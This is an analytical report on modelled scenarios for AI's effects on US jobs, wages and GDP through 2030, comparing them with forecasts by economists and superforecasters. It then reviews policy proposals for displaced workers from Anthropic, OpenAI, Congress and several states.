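*Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the extreme scenario as one in which AI does almost all knowledge work autonomously. The scenario's inputs are less drastic. In them, cognitive occupations account for 62.4% of all tasks, and AI can do about 80% of the work in those occupations, people use it for 48%, and it automates 43%.

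To get the gain in productivity, multiply the share of work done with AI by the gain per task and by 0.6, because labor receives 60% of income and the savings apply only to that part of the economy's costs:

| Scenario | Calculation | Product | Result in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.6 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.6 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

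The short calculation is slightly too high for large gains, because tasks that become much cheaper also take up a smaller share of spending.

GDP rises by more than productivity because investors respond to higher returns by building more machines and data centers. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital receives 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.5 points to GDP, on top of the 3.1% from productivity. Higher unemployment offsets a little of this gain, leaving GDP 8.3% higher.

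A similar calculation gives the fall in office jobs. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 75% of 12%, or 9%, of all tasks, and new tasks replace a quarter of those, so people lose a net 6.75%. Cognitive occupations keep 55.65 of the remaining 93.25 percentage points, or 59.7%. If workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, cognitive employment falls by 4.4%. The full model gives 3.9%, partly because it counts only from mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, people lose 27% of all tasks, and cognitive employment falls by 22% by the same method and 21.5% in the model.

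The model optimistically assumes that there is always enough demand for the remaining work to employ everyone eventually. Cognitive workers in the extreme scenario therefore lose 43% of their tasks but only about half that share of their jobs, and unemployment arises only because wages and people take time to adjust.

### Results for jobs and pay

These are the results for January 2030. The percentages for GDP and wages are differences from an economy without AI, in which GDP grows 2% a year:

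| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
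| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario would be hard to recognize from the unemployment rate. Unemployment would be 4.6%, only 0.4 points above the actual rate in September 2026, even though about four million cognitive jobs would have disappeared.

In the extreme scenario, about 22 million jobs are lost, and unemployment is near the bottom of Amodei's range four months before his original deadline. The model can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't distinguish workers by age or seniority.

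Headlines about AI eliminating one in five white-collar jobs describe only the extreme scenario. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports both that loss of more than 20% and the 4% loss in the substantial scenario. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs in the extreme scenario and that fewer than half of them find new ones. This is roughly the same result expressed as a share of all workers, since cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of workers and 21.5% of that is 13.4%.

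Total pay hardly changes in the extreme scenario. The economy is 32.4% larger than it would otherwise be, but workers receive 45.2% of it instead of 60%, so owners of capital get the whole increase. Cognitive occupations lose 31% of their combined pay, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount because physical workers become scarce relative to everything else. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers.

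### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The 11.9% depends heavily on how quickly pay falls. When AI reduces demand for office work, there is some lower wage at which employers would still keep everyone. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between the actual wage and this lower wage remains after a year. Changing that assumption changes the extreme scenario as follows:

| Gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive employment | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
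|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

AI is equally capable in all four rows. If pay adjusts at once, office workers keep their jobs but earn 42% less than they would have without AI. A policy triggered by rising unemployment would then never take effect. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment therefore rests on the unstated assumption that employers will dismiss people before they cut pay that far.

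Economists don't agree on a value for this input. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests a figure near 90%. But the pay of new hires adjusts much faster, and people who lose a job and find another often accept 10–20% less. Korinek and colleagues chose 50% because the shock would be large, visible and permanent, and because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. The choice matters much less in the substantial scenario, where overall unemployment is only 5.2% even with the input set at 90%.

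The supply of capital is similarly uncertain, and it affects pay more than jobs. If investors are slow to add data centers and machines, the owners of existing ones can charge more, and less of the gain reaches workers. With a much less responsive supply of capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. With an unlimited supply at the usual return, it is 30.1% higher.

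Korinek and colleagues also describe a mixed case that is worse for workers than the substantial scenario. AI is as capable and widely used as in that scenario, but 90% of its use is automation, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, yet total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain. This is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, and it shows that workers can do badly even when growth is too small to compensate them easily.

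### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the recession that could follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. This is its most important omission for unemployment, and means it probably understates unemployment in the extreme scenario. The model also omits financial crises, political resistance and government responses, some of which could reduce unemployment. Reviewers pointed out that it leaves out the extra demand from building data centers.

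The scenarios also assume no advances in robotics, which is why the results stop at 2030. The 33.6% rise in pay outside the cognitive occupations depends on this assumption, because capable robots would compete with the workers whose scarcity raises that pay.

The model doesn't follow individual workers. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas real workers who lose long-held jobs often earn less for years. New entrants join the two groups in proportion to their size, so the model can't show a hiring freeze that mainly hurts graduates. The grouping is also crude. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page explaining the model, suggests that programmers and call center agents may have to become electricians or nurses, but the model counts registered nursing as a cognitive occupation.

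That page also lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The projected decline depends partly on the model's low demand elasticity. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, or believed the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, additional research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and takes decades to pay off. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model doesn't show how that would happen, and Korinek and colleagues instead assume a larger gain per task.

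Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. Unemployment will be a poor guide in that period, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028 and an ordinary recession could hide the difference. The share of work that people do with AI should be more informative.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

For a companion survey in August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI's capabilities. Of these, 24% said AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. While 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would.

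Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for the model. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and about half of that use to be automation. AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation. From these answers, the model projects a median GDP gain of 8.6% and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

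That is much milder than the permanent job losses feared in other polls, but the 4.6% comes from the model, and nobody in this survey forecast unemployment. Korinek and colleagues also used the substantial scenario's values for everything they hadn't asked about, including new tasks and wages, which makes a result similar to that scenario's more likely. The calculation covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. Anthropic's web page gives slightly different figures for the typical respondent, a GDP gain of 10% and unemployment of around 5%, perhaps because those figures come from running the median answers through the model instead of taking the median of everyone's results.

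People also expected less of AI when they thought about their own work. Respondents in cognitive occupations said that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their working hours, but their answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71%. If the lower figure is right, AI would be able to do about 17% of all tasks, less than in even the modest scenario. The eight tasks may leave out parts of these jobs that workers know about, or workers may underestimate how replaceable they are.

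### Low estimates and full automation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* finds that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). At that rate it would take ten years to gain the 0.7% that the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

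Acemoglu adds up cost savings across tasks, as do Korinek and colleagues, so they disagree mainly about the inputs. Acemoglu considers most exposed tasks either low in value or too hard to automate reliably. With the modest scenario's gain per task, six years of growth at his rate would mean people used AI for about 2.3% of all work, not far above the 1.4% in mid-2026. His estimate dates from 2024, before AI agents could do whole tasks, and it now looks low for software. It is easier to defend for work whose results a computer can't check.

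Korinek had earlier studied full automation with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. Wages can keep rising as long as some tasks remain for people and investment keeps pace with automation. Wages collapse once machines can do every task, and can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, other work by Korinek from 2024 describes an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

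The two Korinek models differ on whether any work stays out of AI's reach. In the 2026 paper, 37.6% of tasks are protected from AI until 2030, and the people who do them become scarce and better paid. The other model, with full automation, has no protected tasks. The rise in average wages in the extreme scenario is therefore weak evidence that wages would hold up if robots later became as capable as office software.

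The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan reports their calculation that an economy that becomes ten times richer in 15 years grows 16.6% a year and is a hundred times richer after 30 years. Moll lists five conditions for such growth: AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, it begins to improve itself, people keep spending on what it makes cheap, there is enough demand for all the new output, and no major cyber incident destroys trust. Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of 15.4% in a single year and does not cover the following decades, but it assumes fast adoption and sufficient demand.

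Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shares some of the doubts about adoption, telling NPR that the technology will improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think. In the model, combining the extreme scenario's capability with the modest scenario's use gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of all work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Data from the payments company Ramp, which Nolan cites, also suggest slow adoption, since the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 points in August 2026, to 56.1%. This is weak evidence because a firm that already pays for AI can use it for many more tasks without changing the figure.

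### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy. Some of the researchers are at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants made one set of forecasts for the future they thought most likely and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

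Rapid progress means that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and clerk, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this a 14% chance. Its AI is more capable than that of Anthropic's extreme scenario, which has no new robots, but the economists expected much smaller effects:

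| | Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Fall in labor share by 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall forecast | 2.5% | 1.2 points | 5.0% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.5 points | 6.0% |
| Anthropic, modest | 2.3% | 0.6 points | 3.9% |
| Anthropic, substantial | 3.6% | 3.9 points | 4.6% |
| Anthropic, extreme | About 8% | 14.8 points | 11.9% |

The growth rates for Anthropic's scenarios are the paper's results converted to five-year averages. Economists who assume rapid progress therefore come close to the substantial scenario. Their unemployment forecast is higher, partly because they expect 5% even with slow progress. For workers aged 20 to 24, they forecast 9.5% unemployment in 2030, or 11% with rapid progress.

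The economists explained their caution mainly by slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers, but that may not be the only reason. Assuming rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030, not far below the 30% of tasks in the extreme scenario. The measures differ because a fully automated task takes up no working hours, but the comparison suggests that economists expect AI to help people more often than it replaces them.

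In their overall forecast, business and analytical jobs, a much narrower group than the cognitive occupations, grow from 20.4% of the labor force in 2025 to 21% in 2030 and 22% in 2050. With rapid AI progress, the share stays around 20%, though AI experts expected it to fall to 18% by 2050 and superforecasters expected 16%.

AI experts and superforecasters were otherwise close to the economists in the near term, and both groups forecast growth of 3.7% a year to 2029 if AI progressed rapidly. Forecasts for 2050 differed more. In the same scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 8%, while economists expected 3.5% and 6%.

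Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects on the economy. Different views about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, while different views about how far AI will progress accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), which concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

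Two people who both assume rapid progress can still imagine different AI systems, and the method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past trends. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey.

The medians also leave out a serious risk. If AI progresses rapidly, economists' combined forecasts give a roughly 15% chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. The share was about 62% in early 2026.

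### When AI could do all office work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a separate panel about a much harder milestone. AI would have to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming the milestone is reached by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Because the dates apply only if the milestone comes this century, combining the experts' medians puts the chance by 2050 at about 40%.

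These late dates don't rule out Anthropic's extreme scenario, which requires AI to do about 80% of cognitive work and cost less than human labor, but not to outperform the best professionals everywhere. They do conflict with Amodei's January 2026 view that AI may be more capable than everyone within one or two years.

The panel's forecasts of AI capability may be too low. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

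Some forecasters who expect much earlier dates have also revised their forecasts. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for AI that can do most cognitive work during 2025, then moved them earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier again. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

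## Proposals for displaced workers

Forecasts of how many office jobs AI will eliminate differ so widely that a plan for displaced workers has to cover very different outcomes. In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic recommends that the government take some measures at about 5% unemployment, more at about 10%, and others if the rate exceeds its historical peaks. State legislatures have so far passed much narrower laws, mainly to find out how many jobs AI is eliminating.

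### Anthropic's three tiers

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up or can't find a first job, rules that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, more paid work in care and education |

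The rate was 4.3% when the framework came out, according to Fortune. Anthropic wants the first-tier measures to start now. The main one is an investment account for every American. The federal government already provides these for children, under the name Trump Accounts (Cannon, 2026, *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*). Anthropic would add young adults entering work and people in exposed occupations, then everyone of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or relocate.

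Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. An account of $10,000 earning 7% a year would grow to about $12,250 after three years and $76,000 after thirty. Giving $10,000 to each of the 102 million people in cognitive occupations would cost about $1 trillion.

The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies. Amodei objects that they can currently hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". This is misleading, because broad US index funds already hold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The rule mainly excluded companies that were not yet listed, which in June included Anthropic. AI shares could still help office workers, because the shares may gain value while AI reduces demand for office work.

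At the second tier, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer in every state. The existing extension program, created in 1970, often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. It also warns that many states pay benefits through old computer systems that took months to adjust during the pandemic.

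At the third tier, support could last for years, and payments would move toward a common floor instead of following each person's former pay, so a laid-off lawyer and a laid-off clerk would eventually receive similar amounts. Anthropic lists a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as ways to fund this, but says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. It says the same about universal basic income and a national fund invested in AI.

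New taxes may be necessary because governments tax labor more heavily than capital. Suppose they tax labor income at 25% and capital income at 15%. If labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, tax revenue falls from 21% to 19.5% of national income. Total revenue would still rise by 23%, because the economy in that scenario is 32.4% larger. But the additional revenue would cover only about 40% of the cost of restoring office workers' lost income.

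### Rules to slow displacement

If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. It argues that a slower rollout can be better when a technology causes large disruption and governments can't fully compensate the people it harms. A firm that spread the loss of 100 clerical posts over five years would need fewer layoffs, because about 32 of the clerks would quit anyway at the normal rate for cognitive workers.

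Anthropic insists that such rules must apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. An insurer that keeps its claims staff while competitors automate will have higher costs, and may lose customers until it has to dismiss the staff anyway. A uniform rule would also protect Anthropic from losing business to less cautious AI developers.

The framework doesn't specify what the rules would be. A limit on layoffs would not affect a startup that handles claims with five employees and AI agents, because it has no large staff to lay off. Amodei expects startups of this kind to replace established firms that hesitate to adopt AI. Limits on layoffs could also make employers more reluctant to hire people they may be unable to dismiss. A levy on AI use would apply to these startups, but it would also make AI more expensive for firms that use it to help their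 staff.

The tax credits in the first tier are a milder way to slow displacement. They would go to companies that adopt AI and move employees into substantially different roles. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock but can also keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

### What the unemployment rate misses

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because it is familiar, regularly measured and directly related to the labor market. But the rate lags behind the economy. In the last major financial crisis, US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended.

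A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend unemployment benefits sooner, from the current standard of up to 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). In 2009 the rate passed that level in March, seven months before it reached 10%.

The rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. If 10 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 10%. If three of them stop looking, the rate drops to 7 out of 97, or 7.2%, although nobody has found a job. A government that follows only the rate could then withdraw the second-tier measures.

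The proposals serve graduates poorly for a different reason. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so longer benefits would not help someone who has never had a job. Anthropic's monthly payments would cover new entrants after a period of documented job search, but only in the second tier, which would begin once unemployment had roughly doubled. Until then, the group with the clearest signs of harm so far would have to rely on training grants and a small investment account.

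Falling pay might not activate the trigger at all, as happens in Anthropic's economic model when wages adjust at once. Even when wages adjust more slowly, unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, far below the 25% of 1933 that Gizmodo gives as the US peak. The country would remain in the second tier while labor's share of income fell by a quarter. But an ordinary recession could push unemployment to 10%, and rules that slow AI adoption would then be pointless because AI would not have displaced anyone.

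Anthropic recognizes part of this problem and advises governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share as well, but it gives no thresholds for them. A second trigger based on the share of people in their twenties who have jobs would detect both a drop in hiring and people who stop looking for work.

### Evidence on wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages, which gives them a reason to return to work sooner. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman and colleagues studied a US program for people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. The program paid up to half of the difference, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Anthropic cites the study as evidence that wage insurance raises employment and pays for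 itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and increasing income tax revenue.

Suppose the government pays someone $5,000, and each week of earlier work saves $450 in benefits and brings in $150 in tax. The payment breaks even if the person starts work a little over eight weeks sooner. But people who would have taken the same job on the same day without the payment also receive it. If they make up half of the recipients, the others have to start almost 17 weeks sooner for the government to break even.

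Anthropic describes the evidence from Canada and Germany as less encouraging. The Canadian study was a randomized experiment, so its weaker result is hard to dismiss. The American result also may not apply to many office workers, because the program excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year. An accountant whose pay fell from $80,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing. If many displaced workers compete for the same few openings, a subsidy may only change who gets them.

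How well retraining works depends on the type of program. Evidence on traditional government courses is mixed. Intensive career counseling and job-search help have raised earnings modestly, and websites that recommend vacancies have had modest effects on how many people find work. Anthropic finds the best results in shorter programs connected to particular employers and industries, with significant income gains for participants.

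Those programs mostly serve people on low incomes, and many select applicants for motivation and basic skills, so their results may not show what would happen to a 50-year-old financial analyst. One of the best known, Per Scholas, has trained people for IT support, which is highly exposed to AI. Anthropic has since started a research fund to gather more evidence on which measures would work in an economy transformed by AI.

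### OpenAI's wealth fund and shorter week

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, overlaps with Anthropic's framework on wage insurance, training and automatic increases in support. The triggers for those increases would include displacement in particular regions and industries as well as unemployment, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Including displacement is an improvement, because the closure of several call centers in one city would hardly change the national unemployment rate.

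The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the additional benefits would end once conditions stabilized. This suits a temporary shock, but if demand for office work falls permanently, conditions could stabilize with many people still out of work. Anthropic addresses that case more explicitly. It distinguishes temporary shocks from lasting ones and expects to replace some early measures if the change is permanent.

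OpenAI also suggests trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut. If AI saves a fifth of the work, a firm could keep all its staff by cutting their week from 40 hours to 32. But hourly pay would rise by 25%, and the firm would gain nothing from the time saved, so few employers are likely to do this without incentives or pressure from unions.

The most ambitious idea in OpenAI's paper is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns to citizens. The paper leaves open how to finance the fund. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has separately proposed that companies above a certain value transfer shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund each year. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

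OpenAI's reported offer is much smaller. It has discussed donating 1–5% of its equity to the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $10–50 billion, or roughly $30 to $150 for each American. A 4% return would pay each person between $1 and $6 a year.

### What legislatures have done

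The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, is the best-known bill in Congress on AI and layoffs. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. The senators introduced the bill on November 5, 2025, and it went to the Senate's labor committee. Members of the House introduced a version in June 2026.

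The bill was still pending on December 3, 2026, when *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reviewed such measures. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley justified the bill by saying that experts project unemployment of 10–20% within five years, the same figures Amodei gave in 2025.

States have moved faster by amending existing rules on advance notice of mass layoffs. New York added a question about AI in 2025, though no employer has yet answered yes. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, and Giella reports that it will apply from July 2027. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers will have to give details if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses.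 The state will publish quarterly totals.

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An early version required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated as few as 25 jobs, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The final law keeps the existing 60 days and the usual threshold of 50 layoffs. An earlier version also covered employers that stopped hiring because of AI, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law covers only layoffs, relocations and closures, so it will miss reductions in hiring, the effect for which the evidence is strongest.

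A second New York bill would require more data from companies with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones. They would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how it had changed working hours, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. Both chambers have passed the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, the National Law Review reports.

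An opponent quoted by The Post-Journal (2026) asks whether it would count if a business used ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone. Employers often can't answer such questions reliably. At a Senate hearing in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, much as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, without asking employers to guess why they had not hired someone.

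Germany supports workers before they lose their jobs. Under a law in force since April 2024, the country's employment agency can pay 60% of lost net wages, or 67% for parents, while employees retrain for a different role with the same employer. The benefit is available when structural change threatens a substantial part of the employer's workforce, and nobody has to prove that AI is the cause. It does not help graduates who have yet to find a job.

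### Objections from both sides

Some critics object that AI companies are asking the public to pay for harm from which the companies profit. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Leicht argues that such large reforms won't happen unless someone fights for them, and that OpenAI should use its lobbying power to do so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of the ideas but noted that OpenAI executives support a political group that attacks politicians who promote similar policies.

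Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it names no tax rate and lists new taxes only in the third tier. An earlier set of ideas, which Anthropic did not present as its own positions, included taxes on automation for a scenario with only moderate disruption. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax the AI industry without waiting for mass unemployment and spend the money on training and a stronger safety net.

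Defenders reply that a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank told Goldman that OpenAI is the most interested party in the debate but is right that governments are behind. Gardels argues that the companies are filling a gap left by politicians. That is a good reason to consider the proposals on their merits, though legislators should be most skeptical of measures that would also raise demand for AI companies' shares or restrain their competitors.

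The opposite objection is that governments would slow a useful technology to solve a problem that doesn't yet appear in national employment figures. Palagashvili told the Senate that early evidence shows no broad job losses from AI, and that the weakness in young people's employment may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

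Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* replies that uncertainty is no excuse for not helping workers now. That argument is convincing for better statistics and faster benefit systems, which would help in any recession and leave companies free to adopt AI. It is less convincing for rules that slow displacement, because they could delay lower prices and better services for everyone. Anthropic would hold those rules back until unemployment is around 10%, but by then firms may already have reorganized their work around AI, and slowing further cuts would not bring back the jobs already lost.
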